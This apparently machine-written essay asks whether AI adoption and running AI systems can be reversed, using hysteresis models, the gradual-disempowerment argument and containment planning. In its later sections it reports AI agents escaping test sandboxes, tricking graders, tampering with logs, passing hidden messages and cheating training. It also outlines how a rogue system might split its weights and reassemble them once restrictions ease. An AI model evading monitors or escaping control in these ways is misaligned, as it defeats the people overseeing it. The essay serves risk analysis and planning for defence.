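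Uncertainty moves the two prices apart because it makes waiting worthwhile. At a price of 1.20, a firm outside the market could enter at a profit, but it would regret spending the 4 if the price soon fell. At 0.90, a firm inside is losing money, but if it leaves and the price recovers, it will have to pay the 4 again to re-enter.

If the price rises from 1 to 1.50 and then returns to 1, the firms that entered on the way up stay. They leave only once the price has fallen by almost half from the level at which they entered. This is hysteresis and not just a delay, since the gap between the entry and exit prices narrows but does not close when the price stops varying. Dixit found the effect to be significant even with small sunk costs. With an entry cost of 0.04, a hundredth of the original, firms enter at 1.07 and leave at 0.94, so the gap is still about a fifth as wide as before.

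Firms don't always hold on like this. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, models research projects with unpredictable outcomes and finds that a firm may abandon one while it still expects to make a profit. That may better describe a company that is only trying AI out.

### An office that adopts AI

A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows how this could work for AI. Adopting a system costs an organisation 10, and going back to working without it costs 30. The organisation looks ten years ahead and ignores interest and uncertainty. It adopts the system if the gain is more than 1 a year, because ten years of that covers the cost of adopting it. After that, it goes back only if the system loses it more than 3 a year. If a yearly gain of 2 turns into a yearly loss of 2, the organisation keeps the system, although an identical organisation that had never adopted it would not adopt it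 now.

The driver here is the yearly gain or loss from using AI, not the amount in use, which the organisation itself chooses.

The thresholds also depend on how far ahead people look. A manager who expects to leave in three years, and counts only those years, adopts only if the yearly gain exceeds 3.3 and reverts only if the yearly loss exceeds 10. Looking less far ahead therefore raises both thresholds, but it raises the one for going back by three times as much.

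The cost of reverting is also likely to grow. Frimpong describes how workflows and performance targets adapt to an AI system, and how its outputs enter an organisation's records as if they were facts. Staff leave, and those who stay may get out of practice. Suppose the cost of reverting starts at 5 and rises by 5 a year until it reaches 30. An organisation losing 1 a year would then have one year when going back was worth the money. After that, it would carry on losing the same amount each year unless something else changed.

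### The right to stop and the means to stop

A benefits office might have a contract that lets it drop its AI system at a month's notice, yet be unable to pay benefits without it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an organisation can still have the legal authority and physical access to switch off a system after losing any workable alternative to it. They say we should therefore ask whether delegation is reversible in practice, not whether people have a formal right to withdraw it.

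According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep their options open, whether an alternative is feasible depends on the particular decision, the level of service that is acceptable, the resources available and how long the alternative must last. Paper forms and a telephone might get the benefits office through two days without AI, but not through a year. An office that has coped with short failures may therefore overestimate its ability to withdraw the system.

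Governments can also find it much easier to stop a system than to repair its effects. Frimpong describes a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The authority would have owed that compensation even if it had kept the algorithm, so the expense was no reason to keep it. However, Frimpong also mentions blame avoidance, and officials may delay withdrawing a system if they think doing so will look like an admission of guilt.

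Customers can also make it harder to withdraw a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that very few users still chose it.

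This is weak evidence about loss of control. OpenAI could have ignored the complaints, and it was replacing one AI system with another, not asking people to manage without AI. The episode shows that customers can make a company postpone withdrawing a system, and that withdrawing it can become easier once most of them have moved to something else.

### Gradual disempowerment

In each of these cases, someone outside the organisation could still step in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many separate decisions to use AI could together cause humans to lose influence over whole societies, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

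Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and states serve human interests at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The authors think a less visible reason matters more: economies and states need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments depend on their citizens' taxes and need people to work as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.

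Competition could push firms and states to rely on AI instead of people. A firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind rivals that let AI systems make faster decisions, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers falls behind other states. As people lose their wages, they have less influence as consumers over what the economy produces. A government that can tax AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its people. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to recommend, write and carry out laws.

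Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on government to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the government, can just move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, citizens come to depend more on the state while it depends less on them. Companies that gain from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues say this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. But competition can keep AI in use even without hysteresis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system costs each firm in an industry 5 a year in errors and supervision. A firm that uses it takes 7 a year in sales from rivals that don't, and a firm that gives it up alone loses 7 a year to those that keep it. If every firm uses it, each is 5 a year worse off than if none did. But a firm that stopped alone would save 5 and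 lose 7, so it would carry on even if reverting were free.

Its history doesn't affect this choice, because the firm still faces pressure from its rivals. A regulator could remove that pressure by making every firm stop at once. Each would pay 30 to revert and save 50 over ten years. The regulator would have to enforce the rule, because a firm that secretly readopted the system would pay 10 and gain 20 over ten years. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that companies can lobby against such a rule, and that states also compete with one another, with no regulator above them. Both problems would make it harder to reduce AI use, but neither is a reason to think that reducing it would fail.

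History does matter in other parts of the argument. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it, which makes it more expensive to return the task to people. Citizens who have lost influence over the state also have less power to make it reduce its use of AI. But if the state did stop using AI, it would need taxpayers and soldiers again, and citizens should regain some of their leverage. That could take a long time, but the delay would be a lag rather than hysteresis. Kulveit and colleagues say that the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, but only after two generations.

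*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The use of AI therefore only rises in them, so they describe how people might lose influence but don't test what would happen if that use fell. Rentier states could provide some evidence. If their governments became more responsive after a long decline in oil income, that would suggest that citizens' leverage depends on what the state needs now rather than what it needed in the past.

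### A reversibility threshold for institutions

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when institutions can no longer recover. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Institutions move money and experts from prevention to emergency response, lose the ability to question AI recommendations, and so delegate more decisions.

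The *reversibility threshold* is the point beyond which normal institutional processes can't rebuild that ability. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would take so much investment that an institution comparing costs would keep relying on AI. Like Dixit's exit price, the threshold depends on costs, so anything that made rebuilding cheaper would move it.

Sahoo's equation for human capacity, C, is

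C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − αu)

where D is the share of decisions that institutions make without human deliberation, and u is 1 in a year when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main values, δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, full delegation and complete disuse reduce capacity by 17% a year. That leaves 6% after 15 years and 2% after 20. In the simulations, institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years with these values, and after anything from 8 to 50 years with others.

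The bracket in this equation is never greater than 1, so capacity can't rise whatever people do. If all delegation ended and people used all their remaining capacity, it would stay the same. The equation assumes that every loss is permanent, so it can't be used to find a reversibility threshold or to test whether one exists. It can't produce Sahoo's two stable states either, because any lasting delegation eventually takes capacity to zero. Sahoo also reports some recovery under a full set of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and compulsory human deliberation, but the printed equation can't produce that result. To test the idea, a model would need a term for rebuilding capacity, like the one in Battu's model of adaptive capacity.

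The evidence for the mechanism comes from Sahoo's study of the US federal budget. Sahoo finds that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. But the government may have had different priorities by then, and Sahoo does not test whether more money would have rebuilt the lost capacity. Sahoo also gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion was around 5%.

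### Making it cheaper to go back

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can depend on a system and still be able to stop it. Independent fallback systems, retained experts and tested transition procedures reduce the cost of interruption. In the invented office, a fallback that cut the cost of reverting from 30 to 5 would lower the yearly loss above which going back is worthwhile from 3 to 0.5.

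The fallback has to survive whatever made the organisation stop using AI. A second AI system from another supplier might cover a fault in the first, but not a general shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or institutions.

Rehearsals can show whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. Park and colleagues propose "fire drills", in which people regularly practise doing the work without AI. They argue that people are most vulnerable in the long run when the AI is perfectly reliable, because they then have no reason to practise. A drill could also directly measure the disruption caused by reverting. If the benefits office worked without AI for a week, it would find out how many payments were late and how many extra staff it needed.

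But fallbacks cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. If a fallback costs the office 1 a year, a rival without one saves that amount, and competition will tend to eliminate the fallback before anyone has used it. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every firm to keep one. That would be easier to introduce than a ban on AI, because firms could still use the systems that make them money.

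### How far firms have committed themselves

Most firms in the United States still have little AI use to reverse. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months. In Census figures charted by Poleg, the share using AI by early August ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

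Counting firms understates the share of people who work where AI is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when it weighted firms by their number of employees. Earlier Census figures are lower partly because the survey covered only AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025. It now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

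Other surveys find much wider use of AI, but few signs that firms have given up their alternatives to it. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used some form of AI, but more than 90% said it had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small American businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. They are not a representative sample, but 86% used AI and only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. A firm that uses AI but has kept its staff should find it fairly easy to stop.

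Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in late 2025 that AI use had dropped sharply at businesses with more than 250 employees, as measured by the older Census question. Use has risen since, but the drop suggests that many of those businesses were not yet locked in.

Firms that depend on AI more heavily may be in a different position. In a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits (Texas Border Business, *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, 2026). These answers don't show whether firms would lose a useful tool or be unable to work without it. To find out, a survey would need to ask firms how long it would take to restore their old way of working and what it would cost. It would also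 need to look separately at hospitals, banks and power companies, where a few systems that can't be stopped without serious harm would matter more than the national average.

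## Whether AI systems can be withdrawn once they are running

A firm that has kept its staff can stop using an AI system, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only whoever controls the computers can shut it down completely, and at first that is usually the developer. The state here is therefore the share of running copies that the developer can change or shut down, and the driver is what the developer lets the model access and do. The share starts at 100% and can fall if the developer gives copies away, someone steals them, or a system escapes on its own.

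### A stopped service and a file that stays

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, its *weights*. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. When a company sells a model as a service, customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights, so the company can easily withdraw the model or restore it. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of first withdrawing it, and later retired it despite objections from users who liked it.

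Published weights are different because, once thousands of people have downloaded them, the copies remain even if the developer deletes its own file and never publishes another model. Theft has the same effect, except that the developer may not know who has the weights or that anyone took them.

Neither waiting nor a more cautious policy on later models recalls the published copies, so reversing the driver alone cannot undo the loss of control. A government order to delete the files might do better, and many people would comply. But nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone, because a file on an unplugged drive gives no sign that it exists. Some copies of the weights may therefore always remain, unlike an extinction, which is irreversible because no animals are left.

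How much this matters depends on the model, because stored weights do not become more capable on their own, though people can modify them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that open models make warning signs harder to detect, since people can use and alter them with little oversight. They recommend that governments strengthen the protection of weights.

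Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security programme that began in April 2026. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It was worried that its own models might escape, as well as that outsiders might break in and steal the weights. These measures have to be in place before any weights leave, because they cannot retrieve them afterwards.

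### What keeps a copy running

A file of weights does nothing until it is run, and running a large model takes specialised chips, electricity and usually a network connection, which someone has to pay for or steal. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure, some of which may be enough for a system to survive locally, though not to operate worldwide.

Most copies of an AI system outside its developer's control run because some person or company wants them to. Stopping such a copy means persuading or forcing its owner to shut it down, which may be difficult but is a familiar kind of problem. A self-sustaining population of copies would have no owner, and would have to obtain its own computing power and money, by selling work or breaking into machines, and start new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously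 as "Speculative", the lowest rating on their scale.

If such a population did exist, would it show hysteresis? A model with invented numbers suggests what the answer depends on. Let N be the number of running copies. Left alone, N grows by 10% a day at first and levels off at 10,000, because the copies can get hold of only that many machines. A response team can shut down at most R copies a day, and it finds fewer when there are fewer to find:

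dN/dt = 0.1N(1 − N/10,000) − RN/(N + 100)

With R = 50, the team shuts copies down faster than they spread if fewer than 422 are running, and the population dies out. Above 422, the team is already working at close to full capacity and cannot keep up, so the population settles at about 9,480. Suppose 2,000 copies are running, most of them on the developer's own machines. If the developer switches off 1,600, the team can shut down the other 400. If it can switch off only 1,500, the remaining 500 multiply to about 9,480.

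The equation also has two thresholds for R. A team that can remove just over 10 copies a day will stop a few copies from spreading. To clear an established population, the team must be able to remove more than 255 a day, about 25 times as many. Between those figures, the outcome depends on how many copies there were when the team started.

Noticing early helps more than having a large team. If nobody intervenes, 10 copies grow to the dividing line of 422 copies in about 38 days. Doubling the team's capacity to 100 a day moves the line to 1,013 but gives people only nine more days. Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

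The hysteresis in this model comes entirely from the limit on what the team can do in a day. If cloud companies could recognise the software automatically and remove 15% of the copies every day, however many there were, the population would die out from any starting size and there would be no second stable state. As with the mud in the lake equation, whether there is hysteresis depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows for AI. The model also makes the team's job too easy. It assumes that each copy is easiest to find when copies are rare, but the last few could be the best hidden.

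### Emergencies that people can still manage

Gruetzemacher plans for what to do after an AI system has escaped human control. A response plan can help only if regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. If it is impossible, people have to act before the system escapes. In his scheme, a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, because people might survive but have little say over their future indefinitely.

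He wants different equipment for accidental and adversarial cases. For accidents, the automatic cut-outs should be easy to reset, and any that fail should leave the systems disconnected. Against an AI system that is working to defeat the response, he proposes a series of escalating measures. More senior officials would authorise each successive step, and it would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

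The lowest steps affect at most a single data centre. The middle steps shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The highest steps cut off electricity and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between the lowest and middle steps, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three. The middle steps also require the authorities to reach the machines the system depends on, which may not be possible if it has moved onto people's home computers.

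Two of his adversarial cases fall on opposite sides of the dividing line in the equation. In the "self-exfiltration window", a capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. In the other case, less capable agents have spread across cloud services and household devices in such large numbers that they are hard to remove. The same response could work in the first case and fail in the second.

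*Containment* stops a system from operating freely, and *threat neutralisation* removes it. Gruetzemacher insists on completing neutralisation before relaxing containment. Otherwise, a system could split its weights among many household devices before people cut the network, while a small program monitors the news. When the program finds reports that restrictions are easing, it would reassemble the system and start it with instructions written in advance. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system scattered like this might run very slowly. A simpler failure could occur if people switched the same servers back on and the same software started up again.

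A temporary deep cut in phosphorus was enough to clear the lake with b = 0.52 and keep it clear, because the clear state was stable at the ordinary input. A temporary clean-up of AI copies does not give lasting protection. If the response team shuts down all but one copy and then disbands, the remaining copy grows to 5,000 running copies in about 92 days. The state with no copies is stable only while someone keeps removing new ones, or if nothing is left to start one from. The regrowth would not be hysteresis, because disbanding the team would restore the conditions in which the population grew, and the population would be following those conditions as they changed.

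Gruetzemacher mentions two ways to be nearly certain. People could leave some of the containment in place permanently, for example by restoring the power but not the network, or they could replace all the network and computing hardware. He doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival. If people saw no sign of the system, they would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything.

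### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a worse situation, in which an AI system threatens people on a catastrophic scale and has already spread around the world or soon will. He looks for technical responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He examines three and finds none dependable.

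One way to shut down running AI systems would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the continental United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may be at least as well shielded. There is no practical way to find out how much equipment would fail without trying it.

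The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. An AI system with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did. The pulse would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers. Vermeer thinks the option could make sense only if the equipment proved vulnerable, there were enough weapons, the AI suffered more than people did, and nobody retaliated.

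The second option is to shut down the internet. Governments could interfere with how networks direct traffic to one another, disrupt the system that turns website names into addresses, or physically disconnect cables and equipment. The internet has so many alternative routes that some of it would probably survive, while essential services that depend on it would suffer badly. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown would disrupt an AI system, though he expects the system could still spread.

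The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread through computers and compete with it for resources, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. These tools are attractive because they could multiply as the problem grows, unlike a response team of fixed size. But nobody has shown that they would work, and they could get out of control too. Gruetzemacher notes that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it hunted.

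Vermeer concludes that planning has to happen before a crisis and that preventing this one matters most. His argument is about a late stage, so it does not show that AI systems in general are hard to withdraw. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, though he says they are probably critical parts of an overall strategy.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with similar limits. In four sessions, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. But the scenario assumed that spread, so the exercise is not evidence of how easily agents could spread. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists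 or an AI system. A real government could therefore lose time working out who was responsible while the number of copies grew, a problem the equation leaves out.

### A model taken offline by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was worried about their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it could not check customers' nationality in real time.

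The Commerce Department later lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, puts the suspension at 19 days and says the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access.

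A single letter was enough to cut off customers worldwide from a leading developer's models, because they had only ever had access to the models as a service. It would have done little about a model whose weights customers had downloaded. The episode is also a poor test of whether people can manage without AI, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

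In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report describes how AI agents running on these models got around the isolation and broke into the research systems of OpenAI itself and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use widely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. They spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, and also tried to tamper with logs.

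OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. They had been leaving one another messages on an internal software service, and the activity caused the service to fail. Staff rebuilt it without discovering the messages, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*. The agents then found another way to reach the internet through the same service, and their message board was soon back. This is a small-scale example of the mistake Gruetzemacher warns about, because rebuilding the service removed the messages but not the conditions that had produced them.

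*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By those dates, the break-in ended six days before OpenAI noticed it, so OpenAI's response could not have stopped it and could only prevent another.

That response was still fairly simple because, although the agents had reached other organisations' computers, the models behind them were running in OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately paused its frontier models there for any work in which they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the paused work piece by piece before letting it resume.

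Pausing the models did not undo what they had already done. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, for example, and switching off the agents does not make the code secret again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found the same problem in ordinary products. They examined 695 reported incidents and concluded that people's ability to stop an agent or undo its actions depends heavily on how much the agent does between human checks. When an Amazon coding agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and could not stop it.

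### Pausing and starting again

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting in early September. OpenAI says the stronger security caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

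The new monitoring is supposed to shorten the delay in noticing incidents like the July break-in. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating on every task in the test. A response within an hour would have been useful, but the hour is counted only from when the monitoring detects something.

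After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. By the end of August, most of this work had resumed with new monitoring, though some high-risk training environments were still awaiting manual review. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. Developers may have to rely on withdrawing a model after they discover what it does, because testing may not reveal this in time.

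The clearest case of restoring an old state came in February, before any of these incidents. Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat its training process, for instance by writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist. It threw away three days of training and went back to a version saved before the model had learned this, which is something no lake manager can do. Anthropic also changed the training tasks, since otherwise the old version could have learned the same tricks again. However, going back to a saved version helps only while the developer holds every copy, because it does not affect a later version running somewhere else.

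In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its frontier models, then restarted both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. They found several, including some that led to the live internet. OpenAI says it closed these and found no easy way out that would also have evaded its monitors.

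An outside review published later that month was less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

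In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model before the planned October release.

| What happened in 2026 | What people withdrew | Did it work? | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview learned to cheat in training (February) | Three days of training | Yes, from a saved version | Whether this would help after copies had spread |
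| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Both models, for every customer | Yes | Whether anyone could recall published weights |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | Research models that could run code or reach the internet | Yes, but only after the break-in had ended | How to stop agents whose models run on other people's machines |
| OpenAI improved its security (July and August) | Two weeks of some training, and the largest run until 28 August | Yes, but another model got out in September | Whether a company would keep up a long pause |
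| Claude models entered real systems during tests (disclosed in July) | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Yes, and most had resumed by the end of August | Whether the new monitoring catches everything |
| OpenAI research model reached the internet (September) | Training and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Yes | Whether the repairs will last |
| GPT-6.1 Astra failed to satisfy OpenAI (September) | A planned release | Yes, since the public did not have it yet | Whether OpenAI could have withdrawn it from people who depended on it |

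### Why a good record settles so little

The limited record is encouraging. In these accounts, every system stopped when people withdrew it. There is also no sign of hysteresis, because control would then have stayed lost during the pauses. Another model got out when OpenAI let its models do more again, but that suggests only that control depends on what the models can reach.

However, all of these systems ran on infrastructure that people still controlled. Even a system with two stable states recovers from small disturbances. Someone who had seen the lake with b = 0.52 clear after each of ten small pulses of phosphorus could easily believe that it always would. The equation for AI copies behaves the same way below 422. We should therefore expect a run of successful withdrawals whether or not there is a point beyond which withdrawal fails.

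It would be more useful to know how close these incidents came to such a point. Some facts suggest they came closer than the table implies. OpenAI took days to notice the July break-in, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation with METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. But a model that breaks into someone else's computer is still far from independent. It would also have to get its weights out, find enough hardware to run on, and either keep paying for that hardware or keep it hidden.

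OpenAI says the July incident would have been prevented by its production safeguards at the time, some of which had been deliberately switched off for the tests. It bases this claim on its own testing afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is more independent, but the three people who did it spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

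Developers may also be making a complete withdrawal harder by using AI to guard AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That could greatly improve its chances of noticing a break-in within minutes. But if people then had to shut down AI in general, they would lose most of their security workforce, leaving a much smaller team to deal with any copies that had escaped.
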